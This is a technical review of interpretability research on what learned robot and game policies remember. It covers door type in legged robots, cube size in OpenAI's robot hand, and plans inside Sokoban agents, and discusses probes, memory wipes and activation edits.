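A robot could open both kinds of door without estimating the kind, by pushing and pulling in turn until the door moved. A further experiment produced a policy much like that. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of the teacher with only the student's measurements, one with noise and one without. Neither learned to walk through both kinds of door. They could sometimes open both, but far less reliably than the original teacher. They appeared to push in certain postures and pull in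 others, moving between these postures until the door opened. Because the teacher design has no memory of earlier readings, the robot's posture served as its memory.

### The estimate during a trial

In trials on all four kinds of door, the student's estimate settled on the correct kind. When the estimate was uncertain, it moved between push and pull. In one trial it changed from pull to push at 2.7 seconds, and the policy then commanded the body to move forwards to push the door.

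We would expect this timing if the estimate guided the action, but there are other explanations. The teacher's action and the correct estimate both depend on the kind of door, so training would make the student's action and estimate change together even if they relied on separate parts of its memory. The estimate could also partly follow the movement, because the student receives the speed of its own body, and in training a robot driving forwards at a closed door was usually at a push door. Zhang and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation.

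A common failure is ambiguous in the same way. If the hook does not turn the handle far enough, the door stays latched and neither pushing nor pulling moves it. The robot then rocks back and forth while its estimate alternates between push and pull. It has no sensor for the handle's angle, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it learned to treat its arm's motion as evidence that the handle had turned. A robot that used its estimate would behave this way, but so would one that alternated for some other reason while its estimate changed to match.

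Zhang and colleagues also recorded the recurrent state during simulated trials on right-hinged doors and plotted it with UMAP, a method that draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map while trying to keep similar lists close together. All the trials start in a central cluster. The push and pull trials then move into separate regions, which a straight line on the map could apparently divide.

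The map adds less evidence than it seems to. The estimation loss trained the network to make the kind of door readable by a linear layer, so we should expect some separation. UMAP also distorts distances, so a straight boundary on the map may not correspond to a simple boundary in the original state. And because the robot moves differently at the two kinds of door, a memory of only its recent movements could also produce separate regions.

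### Training without the door-type loss

Removing the door-type loss is a better test of whether the policy needs information about the door type. Zhang and colleagues trained a student without this loss and found that it still learned to distinguish push from pull doors. Its imitation loss fell in much the same way, so the extra training had neither helped nor hurt. They kept the door-type output in the final policy only because it helps people understand what the policy has inferred.

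The network outputs a readable estimate of the door type because its designers trained it to. But imitating the teacher was enough to make the student act differently at the two kinds of door, so the designers did not have to train that distinction separately. This behavior is better evidence of a learned internal model than the estimate is, though with two gaps. The description mentions removing only the door-type loss. If the hinge-angle loss stayed, it could still have trained the network to track which way the door moved. And the student's good imitation does not show what its memory contained.

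Once the door has moved, the policy may not need its memory to tell push from pull. It receives the positions of both the handle and the doorway, and when a door has swung by 10 degrees, a handle 0.8 m from the hinge has moved about 14 cm towards the robot or away from it. Telling them apart is harder before the door has moved, because the robot has to remember that it has already pushed without result.

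Zhang and colleagues also replaced the recurrent part of the student with a network that receives only the current readings, and this version failed to imitate the teacher. They attribute this to noise, which makes it hard to recognise the situation from a single set of readings. The student therefore needs its memory, but perhaps mainly to average out noise.

### An experiment on the memory

Zhang and colleagues do not report altering the estimate or the memory to see whether the robot's actions changed. Altering the displayed probabilities would probably not affect the actions. The policy learned to act just as well without the door-type loss, which suggests that it does not compute its actions from those probabilities. To test for an effect, an experimenter would have to change the recurrent state from which the decoder gets its information.

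The decoder provides a way to do this. Let h be the recurrent state, and suppose that the decoder reads it directly. For a right-hinged door, the estimated odds of push against pull are then given by

ln(p_push / p_pull) = v · h + c

where v is the difference between the decoder's weights for the two kinds and c is a constant. A value of −3 means about a 5 per cent chance of push, if one considers only these two kinds, and +3 means about 95 per cent. As with a linear probe, the smallest change that moves the value from −3 to +3 is

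h′ = h + (6 / ‖v‖²) v

The best time to make the change would be just after the robot has turned the handle of a simulated pull door, pushed without success and switched its estimate to pull. If the policy uses this part of its memory, the robot should drive forwards again instead of backing away. New readings would soon correct the memory, so the experimenter might have to repeat the change at every step for half a second (25 steps). The experiment would also need controls, such as equally large changes in random directions and a change along the direction that encodes the door's mass. If these also made the robot drive forwards, the original change would have disrupted the policy rather than altered its estimate.

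Suppose instead that the displayed estimate flipped to push and the robot still backed away. The simplest conclusion would be that the policy encodes the information but doesn't use it, although it might be using a second copy elsewhere in its memory. To check, the experimenter could replace the whole recurrent state with one from a trial on a push door. That would also replace the memory of the robot's recent movements, so the two trials would have to match closely up to that point.

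Repeating the experiment on the student trained without the door-type loss would be even more informative. That student has no decoder output for the kind of door, so the experimenter would first have to fit a probe, as researchers did with a robot hand whose memory had never been trained to output any estimate. If changing what the probe reads made the robot push instead of pull, that would show that imitation alone had produced an internal estimate that guides the action.

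### An estimator that supplies the policy

In a newer design, an estimate of how the object opens is an input to the part that chooses the actions. *OpenHEART* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, trained to open cabinets, doors and drawers of many shapes. The estimate comes from a separate component, the Articulation Information Estimator (ArtIEst). This makes ArtIEst a built-in model, even though its contents are learned.

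For a hinged object, ArtIEst estimates the vector from the centre of the handle straight to the hinge axis. Its direction indicates which way the object opens, and its length is the radius of the handle's path. A drawer has no hinge, so Lim and colleagues assign it a downward vector of length 1. They use the same direction as for a panel hinged at the bottom because pulling either one open takes a similar motion. The vector describes the motion the robot needs, and does not always distinguish one mechanism from another.

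ArtIEst makes two estimates. The first, α_ext, comes mainly from the shapes and positions of the handle and the panel. The second, α_prop, also uses readings from the robot's body, including their recent history. A third network, the belief gate, chooses a number γ between 0 and 1 and mixes them:

α_mix = (1 − γ) α_ext + γ α_prop

The training loss is the mean squared error between the estimated and true vectors. For α_prop, the loss applies only while the object is opening, because the robot's body readings contain little information about the hinge before then. In one test, a cabinet looked as if it might open to the right or upwards. The first estimate's error fluctuated, while the second's fell as the door moved, and the gate shifted towards the second estimate.

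Lim and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single estimator that combines all the inputs, similar to the one in the ETH Zurich policy. On objects not used in training, ArtIEst's estimated direction was off by an average of 13 degrees before contact and 3.9 degrees during it. The single estimator was off by 15 and 3.5 degrees, so it was slightly more accurate during contact. An estimator without the body readings was still off by 13 degrees during contact. Most of the improvement therefore came from handling the object, and fairly little from dividing the estimator in two.

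The mixed vector goes straight into the policy, so an experimenter could overwrite it with the vector for a left-hinged door and watch which way the arm pulls. Lim and colleagues do not report doing this. The policy might partly ignore the vector, because it also receives half a second of body readings from which it could infer the direction. Lim and colleagues did measure how strongly the actions depended on the points describing the handle's shape, and repeating that calculation for the vector would be an easy first check.

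One of their comparisons suggests that a correct description of the hinge is not enough. They adapted the ETH Zurich teacher to the new task and gave it the true vector, but described each handle only by its centre. It opened the object by at least a third of its range in 62 per cent of attempts with training objects and 51 per cent with new ones. The full system did so in 79 per cent of attempts with both kinds of object. It had to estimate the vector, but it also received the handle's shape and a history of body readings.

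### Controllers that need the direction in advance

Model-based door controllers start from a description of the door. In model predictive control, a program uses equations for the robot and the door to predict the results of possible movements over a short period. It carries out the first part of the best one, then predicts again from the new situation. According to Zhang and colleagues, such controllers need a path to follow, and planning that path requires the door's opening direction and precise dimensions.

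Calvert's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, reviews several systems with such requirements. Axelrod and Huang described a tracked robot in 2015 whose operator specified the kind of door and handle, which determined the fixed routine it ran. A 2023 planner by Jang and others takes the kind of door, its range of movement and the handle's position as inputs. Another 2023 system, by Sleiman and others, took an ANYmal robot through a spring-loaded pull door with a plan computed in advance from a known model. *Diffusion Policy for Coordinated Control of a Nonholonomic Mobile Base* (2026) adds that most model-based methods rely on a separate estimator to locate the handle, and that their hand-written sequences of stages can fail when a door violates the designers' assumptions.

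Spot, a commercial four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, also relies on its user for part of the door's description. The example program in Boston Dynamics' *Arm Services* asks the user to select the handle and the hinge in an image. According to the company's *Protocol Documentation*, the command for grasping a handle and opening the door has fields for the hinge side and the swing direction. The direction may be optional, though. According to the company's account in The Robot Report, an operator only has to indicate the handle and the hinge side, and Spot then pushes or pulls the door.

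A hand-built system can also work out on its own which way a door opens. A wheeled robot by Kang and others does this by turning the handle and then following a programmed push-and-pull routine. To an observer, this could look much like the ETH Zurich robot trying both directions. Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same title as the dissertation, describe a humanoid that estimates the state of a door from its cameras. People write its door routines as a tree of actions and conditions, which they can inspect and edit while the robot is running. They can therefore read in the program how a condition affects the robot's next action, without having to alter the robot's memory to find out.

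## What a robot hand remembers about a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Unlike the ETH Zurich robot's policy, it was not trained to estimate anything about the object it handled. After training, they fitted probes to the policy's recurrent state to see whether that state contained physical facts about the cube, such as its size.

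A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces to turn, and the network learned only to carry out the turns. Its two kinds of movement were a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees, and a flip, which turns the whole cube so that a different face is on top. Any model in the network would therefore be a model of the cube as a physical object, not of how to unscramble the colours.

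### Training on many simulated cubes

The policy ran 12.5 times a second. Each time, it received the positions of the five fingertips, the position and orientation of the cube, and how far the cube and its faces were from the current goal. It then chose a movement for each of 20 joints. It never received the cube's size or mass. Its memory was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 1,024 units.

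All the training took place in simulation, beginning with a single environment based on measurements of the real hand. The training program then gave each physical parameter a range and drew a random value from it for each trial. To adjust a range, the program set that parameter to one end of its range and measured the average number of goals the policy reached. It moved that end outwards if the average was high enough and back inwards if the average was too low. The researchers call this automatic domain randomization. By the end of training, the simulated Rubik's cubes measured 49 to 66 mm across and weighed 36 to 158 g, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

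Akkaya and colleagues expected this variety to make the policy learn about its environment during each trial. A network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every combination of size, friction and gravity, but one with a memory can adjust during the trial. They call this meta-learning and define it as updating a belief about the transition function as well as the cube's present position.

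On the real hand, the best policy completed a full test sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. A full sequence is as hard as solving a well-scrambled cube. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces.

### Flips that get faster

If the policy learns about the cube during a trial, it should become quicker. In 10,000 simulated trials, the average flip time fell by roughly 1.6 seconds after the first flip, to about 4 seconds. The timings include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, the average would have improved as trials with difficult physics dropped out early, even if the policy had learned nothing.

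Later flips were faster partly because the cube was already well placed in the hand, whereas each trial began with the cube in a random position. To separate this effect from memory, Akkaya and colleagues wiped the recurrent state after the 10th and 30th flips, without moving the hand or the cube. The next flip took noticeably longer, and the times then fell again, so the memory does contribute. But the slowdown was much smaller than at the start of a trial, which suggests that the cube's starting position accounts for much of the slow first flip.

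In another test, Akkaya and colleagues changed the physics mid-trial without wiping the memory. Flips slowed down again, and the policy failed more often than it did after a wipe. They suggest that the policy made movements suited to the old physics. If so, outdated information did more harm than no information, which would be good evidence that the memory held something specific about the environment. However, a cube that suddenly changes size or becomes slippery is hard to hold whatever the memory contains. One could separate these explanations by changing the physics and wiping the memory at the same time. If outdated information caused the extra failures, the wipe should prevent some of them.

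They also disabled a random joint. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but hands that lost a joint mid-trial never did quite as well as hands that had lacked one from the start. The memory may have become partly fixed while the joint still worked, or the other hands may have done better only because they had at least ten more flips to adjust. *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (2025) describes a similar adjustment in four-legged robots with a failed joint. Policies with memory compensated for the bad joint, while policies without memory that had trained on such failures took short, cautious steps.

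These experiments are good evidence that the hand uses its memory to adjust to its circumstances, but they do not show that it represents size, friction or gravity. A policy could also get faster by keeping track of which recent movements had worked, without estimating why.

### Reading the cube's size from the memory

To find out what the memory contained, Akkaya and colleagues recorded it at four moments, from 0.08 to 9.6 seconds into a trial. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, a hidden state h and a cell state c, and the probe received their sum, z = h + c. For each physical parameter, they trained a separate probe to judge whether its value was above or below average:

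p̂ = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

W₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂ are the probe's own weights. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The middle layer had 64 units, so the probe could compute much more than a weighted sum. The researchers tested it on environments with newly drawn values.

At the first step, the probes did about as well as guessing. Within a few seconds, accuracy rose above 80 per cent for cube size but stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for mass. Even 60 per cent may mean little, because the dividing line between lighter and heavier Rubik's cubes was 90.2 g. If the masses were spread evenly from 36 to 158 g, always answering "heavier" would be right 56 per cent of the time.

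Akkaya and colleagues think the difference reflects what the task requires, since a larger cube makes turning a face harder than a heavier one does. For comparison, they examined a second policy that turned a solid block to requested orientations. Its memory contained more information about mass, and weight probably mattered more for its task because it tossed the block around. This explanation is plausible, but size may also be easier to sense. The positions of fingers gripping a cube indicate its width fairly directly, while the policy received no force readings that would indicate its weight.

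### What 0.9 bits amounts to

An above-or-below answer is crude, so the researchers also divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins and trained a probe to give a probability for each. The entropy of those probabilities measures the probe's uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all eight bins are equally likely, each pᵢ is 1/8 and H is 3 bits. Ruling out half of them leaves four equally likely bins, and H falls to 2 bits, so each halving of the possibilities reduces H by one bit.

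Within five seconds, the entropy fell by about 0.9 bits to 2.1 bits, equivalent to the uncertainty among 2^2.1 ≈ 4.3 equally likely bins. For the Rubik's cube, each bin was about 2.1 mm wide, so the remaining uncertainty covered roughly 9 mm of the 17 mm range. The probe's predictions could distinguish a large cube from a small one but were far too imprecise to measure the cube's size.

The entropy then levelled off at around 2 bits. Akkaya and colleagues take this to mean that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act optimally. This goes well beyond the evidence, because they trained the probe on memories from 4.8 seconds into a trial and applied it at other times, so it may have decoded later memories less accurately. Entropy also measures the probe's confidence, which can be high even when its predictions are wrong. Cross-entropy is a safer measure because it penalises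 confident mistakes. If its average were also 2.1 bits, the 0.9 bits would be real information about the cube.

The researchers also compared four block-turning policies trained with different amounts of variety. After 4.8 seconds, a probe judged the block's size correctly 68 per cent of the time for the policy with the least varied training, and 75, 79 and 83 per cent for the others as variety increased. The researchers measured variety by the average logarithm of the widths of the parameter ranges. This rose from −0.881 to 0.305, so the ranges in the most varied training were typically e^1.186 ≈ 3.3 times as wide as in the least varied.

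The trend fits the researchers' hypothesis, but the policies differed in more than the variety in their training. The first three were snapshots of a single training run after 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days, and the fourth came from a longer, larger-scale run. Longer training alone might have improved the memory. Blocks are also easier to sort when their sizes vary widely, so if the researchers tested each policy on its own range of sizes, some of the rise would not reflect better memory.

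### Whether the probe finds the size or works it out

A probe with 64 hidden units can learn a good deal by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much, using a language network and probes that label each word with its part of speech. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Door" might always count as a verb. Since the network had no reason to learn these labels, a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. The probe's selectivity is

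selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels and 92.8 on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels but only 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. Shrinking the first probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real labels.

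*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but these tasks have been criticised. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by that measure, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. A network that represents which word it is reading already gives the probe most of what it needs to predict those labels.

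Akkaya and colleagues report no control task, but their probe was less able to rely on memorised labels. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in training and testing. The hand's probe was tested on newly drawn environments, where random labels memorised in training would not help. Memorised labels therefore cannot explain the probe's accuracy, which was above 80 per cent.

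More likely, the probe computed the size from other information. Even if the memory held only the latest fingertip positions, a small neural network could learn to compute the size from them, because fingers on opposite sides of a 66 mm cube are farther apart than on a 49 mm cube. The size would then not count as "learned" in Li and colleagues' sense. One could check this by fitting the same 64-unit probe to the policy's inputs, both from a single step and from the last few seconds, but the study reports no such comparison. The probe's poor accuracy at the first step is not a substitute, because the fingers may not yet have closed around the cube.

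*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) includes this kind of baseline. In one of its tasks, a robot has to intercept a target that disappears from view. Linear probes read the target's motion from the current observation, the recurrent memory, both, or the time elapsed. The probes use data from 0.6 seconds into the episode, after the target has disappeared and before the robot has moved, so neither the latest image nor the robot's movement can reveal the target's motion.

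An untrained network is another useful baseline, since a recurrent network with random weights also mixes recent inputs into its state. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues studied policies for a simulated grasping arm in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021). A policy with random weights already grouped situations by how much reward they brought, but only when a separately trained network had first compressed the raw camera images. The hand's policy also received processed inputs, such as the cube's position, so some of the order in its memory could have come from those inputs. Akkaya and colleagues report no untrained baseline either.

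### Whether the policy uses the size

Even if the size is in the memory, the policy may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they held information the task did not require. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the judgement. A probe could still read the tense of other sentences from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same design trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word representations learned in earlier training. When the networks started with random representations instead, accuracy fell to about 61 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

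The equivalent test for the hand would be to train it on cubes of a single size and then probe its memory while it handles cubes of other sizes. The four block-turning policies come fairly close to this. The policy with the least varied training had the least need to track the block's size, yet the probe still identified the size from its memory with 68 per cent accuracy. That is 18 points above guessing, more than half of the best policy's 33-point margin. A substantial part of the size information that the probe can read may therefore be a by-product of handling the block.

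Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses one kind of information by removing it and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fit a linear probe and then delete the direction it reads. To do this, they make the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's weighted sum to zero, so the probe gives the same reading for every input. They fit a new probe to what remains, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does appreciably better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. They also give the true information back to the network and retrain its final layer, to check whether the deletion removed anything else that mattered.

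They tried this on BERT, a language network that predicts words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information did not make BERT's predictions any worse: 94.0 per cent were correct before and 94.2 after. Deleting information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut the figure from 94.1 to 61.9, while deleting as many random directions cut it only to 89.7. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much BERT relied on the information. These figures are for words that BERT could see. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so this information may be slightly useful when the word is hidden and unused when it is visible.

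Wiping the hand's memory is a much less specific test because it deletes everything at once, including any information about the hand's own recent movements, delays in its motors or a disabled joint. The hand flips the cube more slowly afterward, which shows that some of the deleted information matters, but not that information about the cube's size does.

Wiping a robot's memory can have a large effect without being any more informative. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reset a simulated humanoid's recurrent state before every action. The robot failed all 21 walking tests, each within 1.3 seconds, after succeeding in 19 of them without the resets. They note that this shows the robot depends on the state as a whole. A walking robot may need its state just to keep its steps in time. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural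 Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023), pushing the recurrent state in the direction it was already changing shifted the timing of the robot's gait, while pushes at right angles had almost no effect.

Other recent studies train the policy to represent the facts it needs, much as the ETH Zurich team did with doors. Pan, Wang and colleagues (*SleepWalking*, 2026) trained a legged robot without terrain sensors to reconstruct the terrain and its body's state from its memory. Linear probes could recover some of this information from every layer up to the one just before the action, which makes it more plausible that the policy uses it. But the policy might not have represented this information if it had only been trained to walk.

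*Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026) reports that a robot hand trained to rotate objects performed much worse without the reconstruction objective, dropping them about five times per trial. The hand apparently benefited from learning to represent the object, whereas the ETH Zurich robot did not need its door-type loss. The reconstruction objective may also have made learning easier in other ways.

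### Changing what a robot remembers

A more direct test would be to edit the hand's memory so that it represents a small cube as large. If the policy uses the remembered size, the fingers should open wider before they next grip the cube. Researchers have made comparable edits to single concepts in a puzzle-playing agent, but Akkaya and colleagues report none for the hand.

Such edits are easier in robots that store past observations in a separate memory bank, because the experimenter knows where to find the observations. In one task, *MomentMem* (2026) swapped the colours in a robot's stored images, and the robot then placed objects to match the swapped colours. This is better evidence that the robot uses its memory than the effect of a wipe, because the change in behaviour matches the content of the edit.

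Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) show in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* that a change in movement alone is not enough to establish that memory guides a robot's actions. Their robot has to return a block to the tray it came from. They created pairs of histories that ended with identical camera images and sensor readings, so only the memory could indicate the right tray. Swapping the memories changed the robot's movement in all 64 pairs. The robot headed for the right tray 73 per cent of the time, but it did so for both histories under all three settings of the policy's random choices in only 20 pairs. In another task, swapping the memories changed every movement but never the choice of tray.

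Replacing the memory partway through a run had a much clearer effect. Two policies each received memories from runs with the opposite target, and in all 48 continuations per policy the robot committed to the target in the replacement memory. When each run's own memory was restored instead, the robot still succeeded in all 48 continuations for one policy and 47 of 48 for the other, so the act of replacement itself did not redirect the robot.

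On a real two-armed robot, exchanging the memories changed the joint movements by 0.0076 radians on average, while changing only the policy's random choices changed them by 0.0674 radians, almost nine times as much. The hand's policy also gives probabilities for its movements, so an experimenter who edited its memory of the cube's size would need many trials to tell whether the edit had widened the grip or it had widened by chance.

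## Plans found inside a Sokoban player trained without a model

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a character pushes boxes around a walled board until every box is on a target. It involves no robot, but it is a good test case because the agents in these studies (the programs that control the character) learned by model-free reinforcement learning, and the simulator always has the true state of the board. Besides reading information from an agent's memory, researchers have edited part of a plan stored there and checked whether the agent's moves changed to match.

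The character can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner can never come out. One careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes obvious.

### An agent with no planner built in

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network built only from general-purpose parts could learn to plan without being given a planning procedure. Their evidence was behavioural. The agent coped with new levels, learned from relatively little data and did better when it had extra time to compute. Planning would explain all of this, but so might a large set of rules of thumb.

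The design is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM like the robot hand's memory, but with its numbers laid out on a grid. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC agent with three such layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of an 8 by 8 board. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours and a summary of the whole layer. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

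Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million moves. It received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every move. After training, it solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen.

### What counts as planning

Reinforcement learning researchers usually say that an agent plans when it uses a model of its environment to choose actions with good long-term results. If that model must be built in, a model-free agent cannot plan by definition. Bush and colleagues therefore require instead that the agent form plans (sequences of possible future actions), that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does.

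Evaluation is the hardest part of the definition to establish. Suppose a network recalled a stored route for each familiar arrangement of walls and followed it. It would have a plan that influenced its actions, but it would not meet the definition because it never checked where the route led.

### Reading a plan from the memory

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and looked for two pieces of information at each square: the direction from which the character will next enter it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended.

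For each square, a linear probe computes five scores,

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 activations at that square in one layer and wₖ is the probe's list of weights for value k. The highest score is the probe's answer. With five lists of 32 weights, the probe has 160 parameters.

The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). For the label "up", P is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and R is the share of true "up" squares that it identifies. In the second layer, the probe for boxes scored 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions. A probe given only the raw contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. For the character's movements, the probe on the third layer scored 0.80 to 0.84, while the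 probe on the raw contents scored 0 for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth.

This baseline is weak because one raw square shows only what stands on it, while the activations there can include information from the whole board. A probe given the raw contents of a 3 by 3 patch did better, scoring 0.40 to 0.42 for boxes, but still far below the probes trained on activations. The plan therefore appears to be "learned" in Li and colleagues' sense. A probe with 160 weights is also much too simple to solve Sokoban by itself.

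The agent seems to store its plan by location on the board, with no easily readable list of when each move will happen. Bush and colleagues looked for an ordered list of its next ten actions, using probes that read a whole layer and had 10,240 parameters. These did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

### Plans that improve while the agent waits

If the agent builds its plan by gradual search, the plan should improve with more time. Bush and colleagues held the character still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans became better predictions of the agent's later actions. During training, these pauses began to help the agent solve more levels at about the time the plans became readable.

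*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes another Sokoban agent, a DRC, that gained this time without being held still. It often moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more computation before it had to commit to a push. The paper found that training encouraged this behaviour.

One of Bush and colleagues' handmade levels shows what the extra ticks do. A box stands at the entrance to a corridor 14 squares long, just to the left of a target. A second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box right onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor.

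After three ticks, the decoded plan is to make this push, and if the agent isn't made to wait, it makes the push and fails. If the character is kept still instead, another part of the plan grows backwards from the far box, along the corridor towards the mouth, until it reaches the near target. The plan now takes the character through the square where the first push would leave a box. Over the next few ticks, the plan for the near box changes to pushing it down, out of the way. Once the agent can move, it does this and solves the level.

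The agent needed to wait longer when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, 2 steps of waiting when it was 10 squares long, and 3 steps when it was 14. A search that advances a few squares at a time would produce this pattern, but a stored response to how the corridor's entrance looks would not.

Bush and colleagues give other examples that look like evaluation. In some, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. They picked these examples from levels they had designed, so we can't infer from them how often the agent revises a bad plan.

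### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans influence the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

Adding the weight list wₖ raises the probe's score for value k by wₖ · wₖ, the squared length of the list. Adding the list for "never" therefore pushes the probe's prediction for the square towards "the character will not come here".

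The researchers built 25 levels in which the character could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each type. Without edits, the agent took the shorter option. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short option and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random lists of numbers of similar length.

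| Success rate (per cent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's path, probe's weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Character's path, random numbers | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random edits to the character's path worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely. In the third layer, they worked in 27.8 per cent of levels on average, but the spread is so wide that at least one of the five lists of random numbers must have worked in well over half of the levels. Almost any disturbance along the short path may sometimes turn the character away from it. The box result in the third layer is more convincing, because random edits hardly ever sent the box the long way.

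Bush and colleagues also tried writing only the direction, without the "never" edits. Success fell in both types of level, but much more in those that tested the character's path. Steering the character therefore depended heavily on the "never" edits that closed off the short path.

The most telling edits were in 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without waiting. Bush and colleagues wrote in only the direction from which the character would step onto the target at the corridor's mouth on its way in. This changed 32 of the 2,048 numbers in a layer. In the second layer, the edit often made the agent push the near box aside and solve the level, although the edit did not refer to the box. Some later computation must have combined the character's new path with the plan for the box. Writing the box's new direction into the second layer worked no better than writing random numbers,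 but writing it into the third was much more effective. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer or between the second and third.

### The search in the weights

These experiments show the plan growing and changing, but not what makes it grow. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights of a DRC agent trained on 10 by 10 boards. Each layer of the agent holds 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. They examined all 96 channels. In 20 of them, a high value at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Another 10 show the same for the character, and 29 combine several directions. Anyone who knows what these 59 "path channels" represent can read the plan from them without a probe.

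The weights that connect the path channels extend a plan from one square to the next. In a much simplified form, let r(x) be the strength of the plan to push a box right from square x in a row. One update is then roughly

r′(x) = a r(x − 1) + b r(x + 1) − c o(x)

where a, b and c are positive weights and o(x) is 1 if something blocks the push and 0 otherwise. The first term extends the plan forwards, because a box pushed right from x − 1 arrives at x. The second extends it backwards from a target, because a box that is to leave x + 1 must first get there from x. The third makes the plan negative at an obstacle, and the other two terms then spread this negative value along the route and erase it. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

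The first two terms contain part of a transition function, in the sense used earlier for doors, because they encode where a box will be after a push. This knowledge is the same on every board, and Taufeeque and colleagues found it by inspecting the weights. They also tested what the negative values do in a level where the search runs into a wall. When they forced those values to be positive, the search no longer backed up, and the finished plan led through the wall.

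They then stopped channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels disrupted does not fully explain this difference, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the number of levels solved by 41.3 per cent.

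Editing the channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along a probe's weights. For the character's movements, channel edits succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time and probe edits 20.7 per cent. For boxes, the rates were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore read a fact accurately without reliably showing where the network uses it, so a failed edit is hard to interpret because the experimenter may have edited the wrong numbers.

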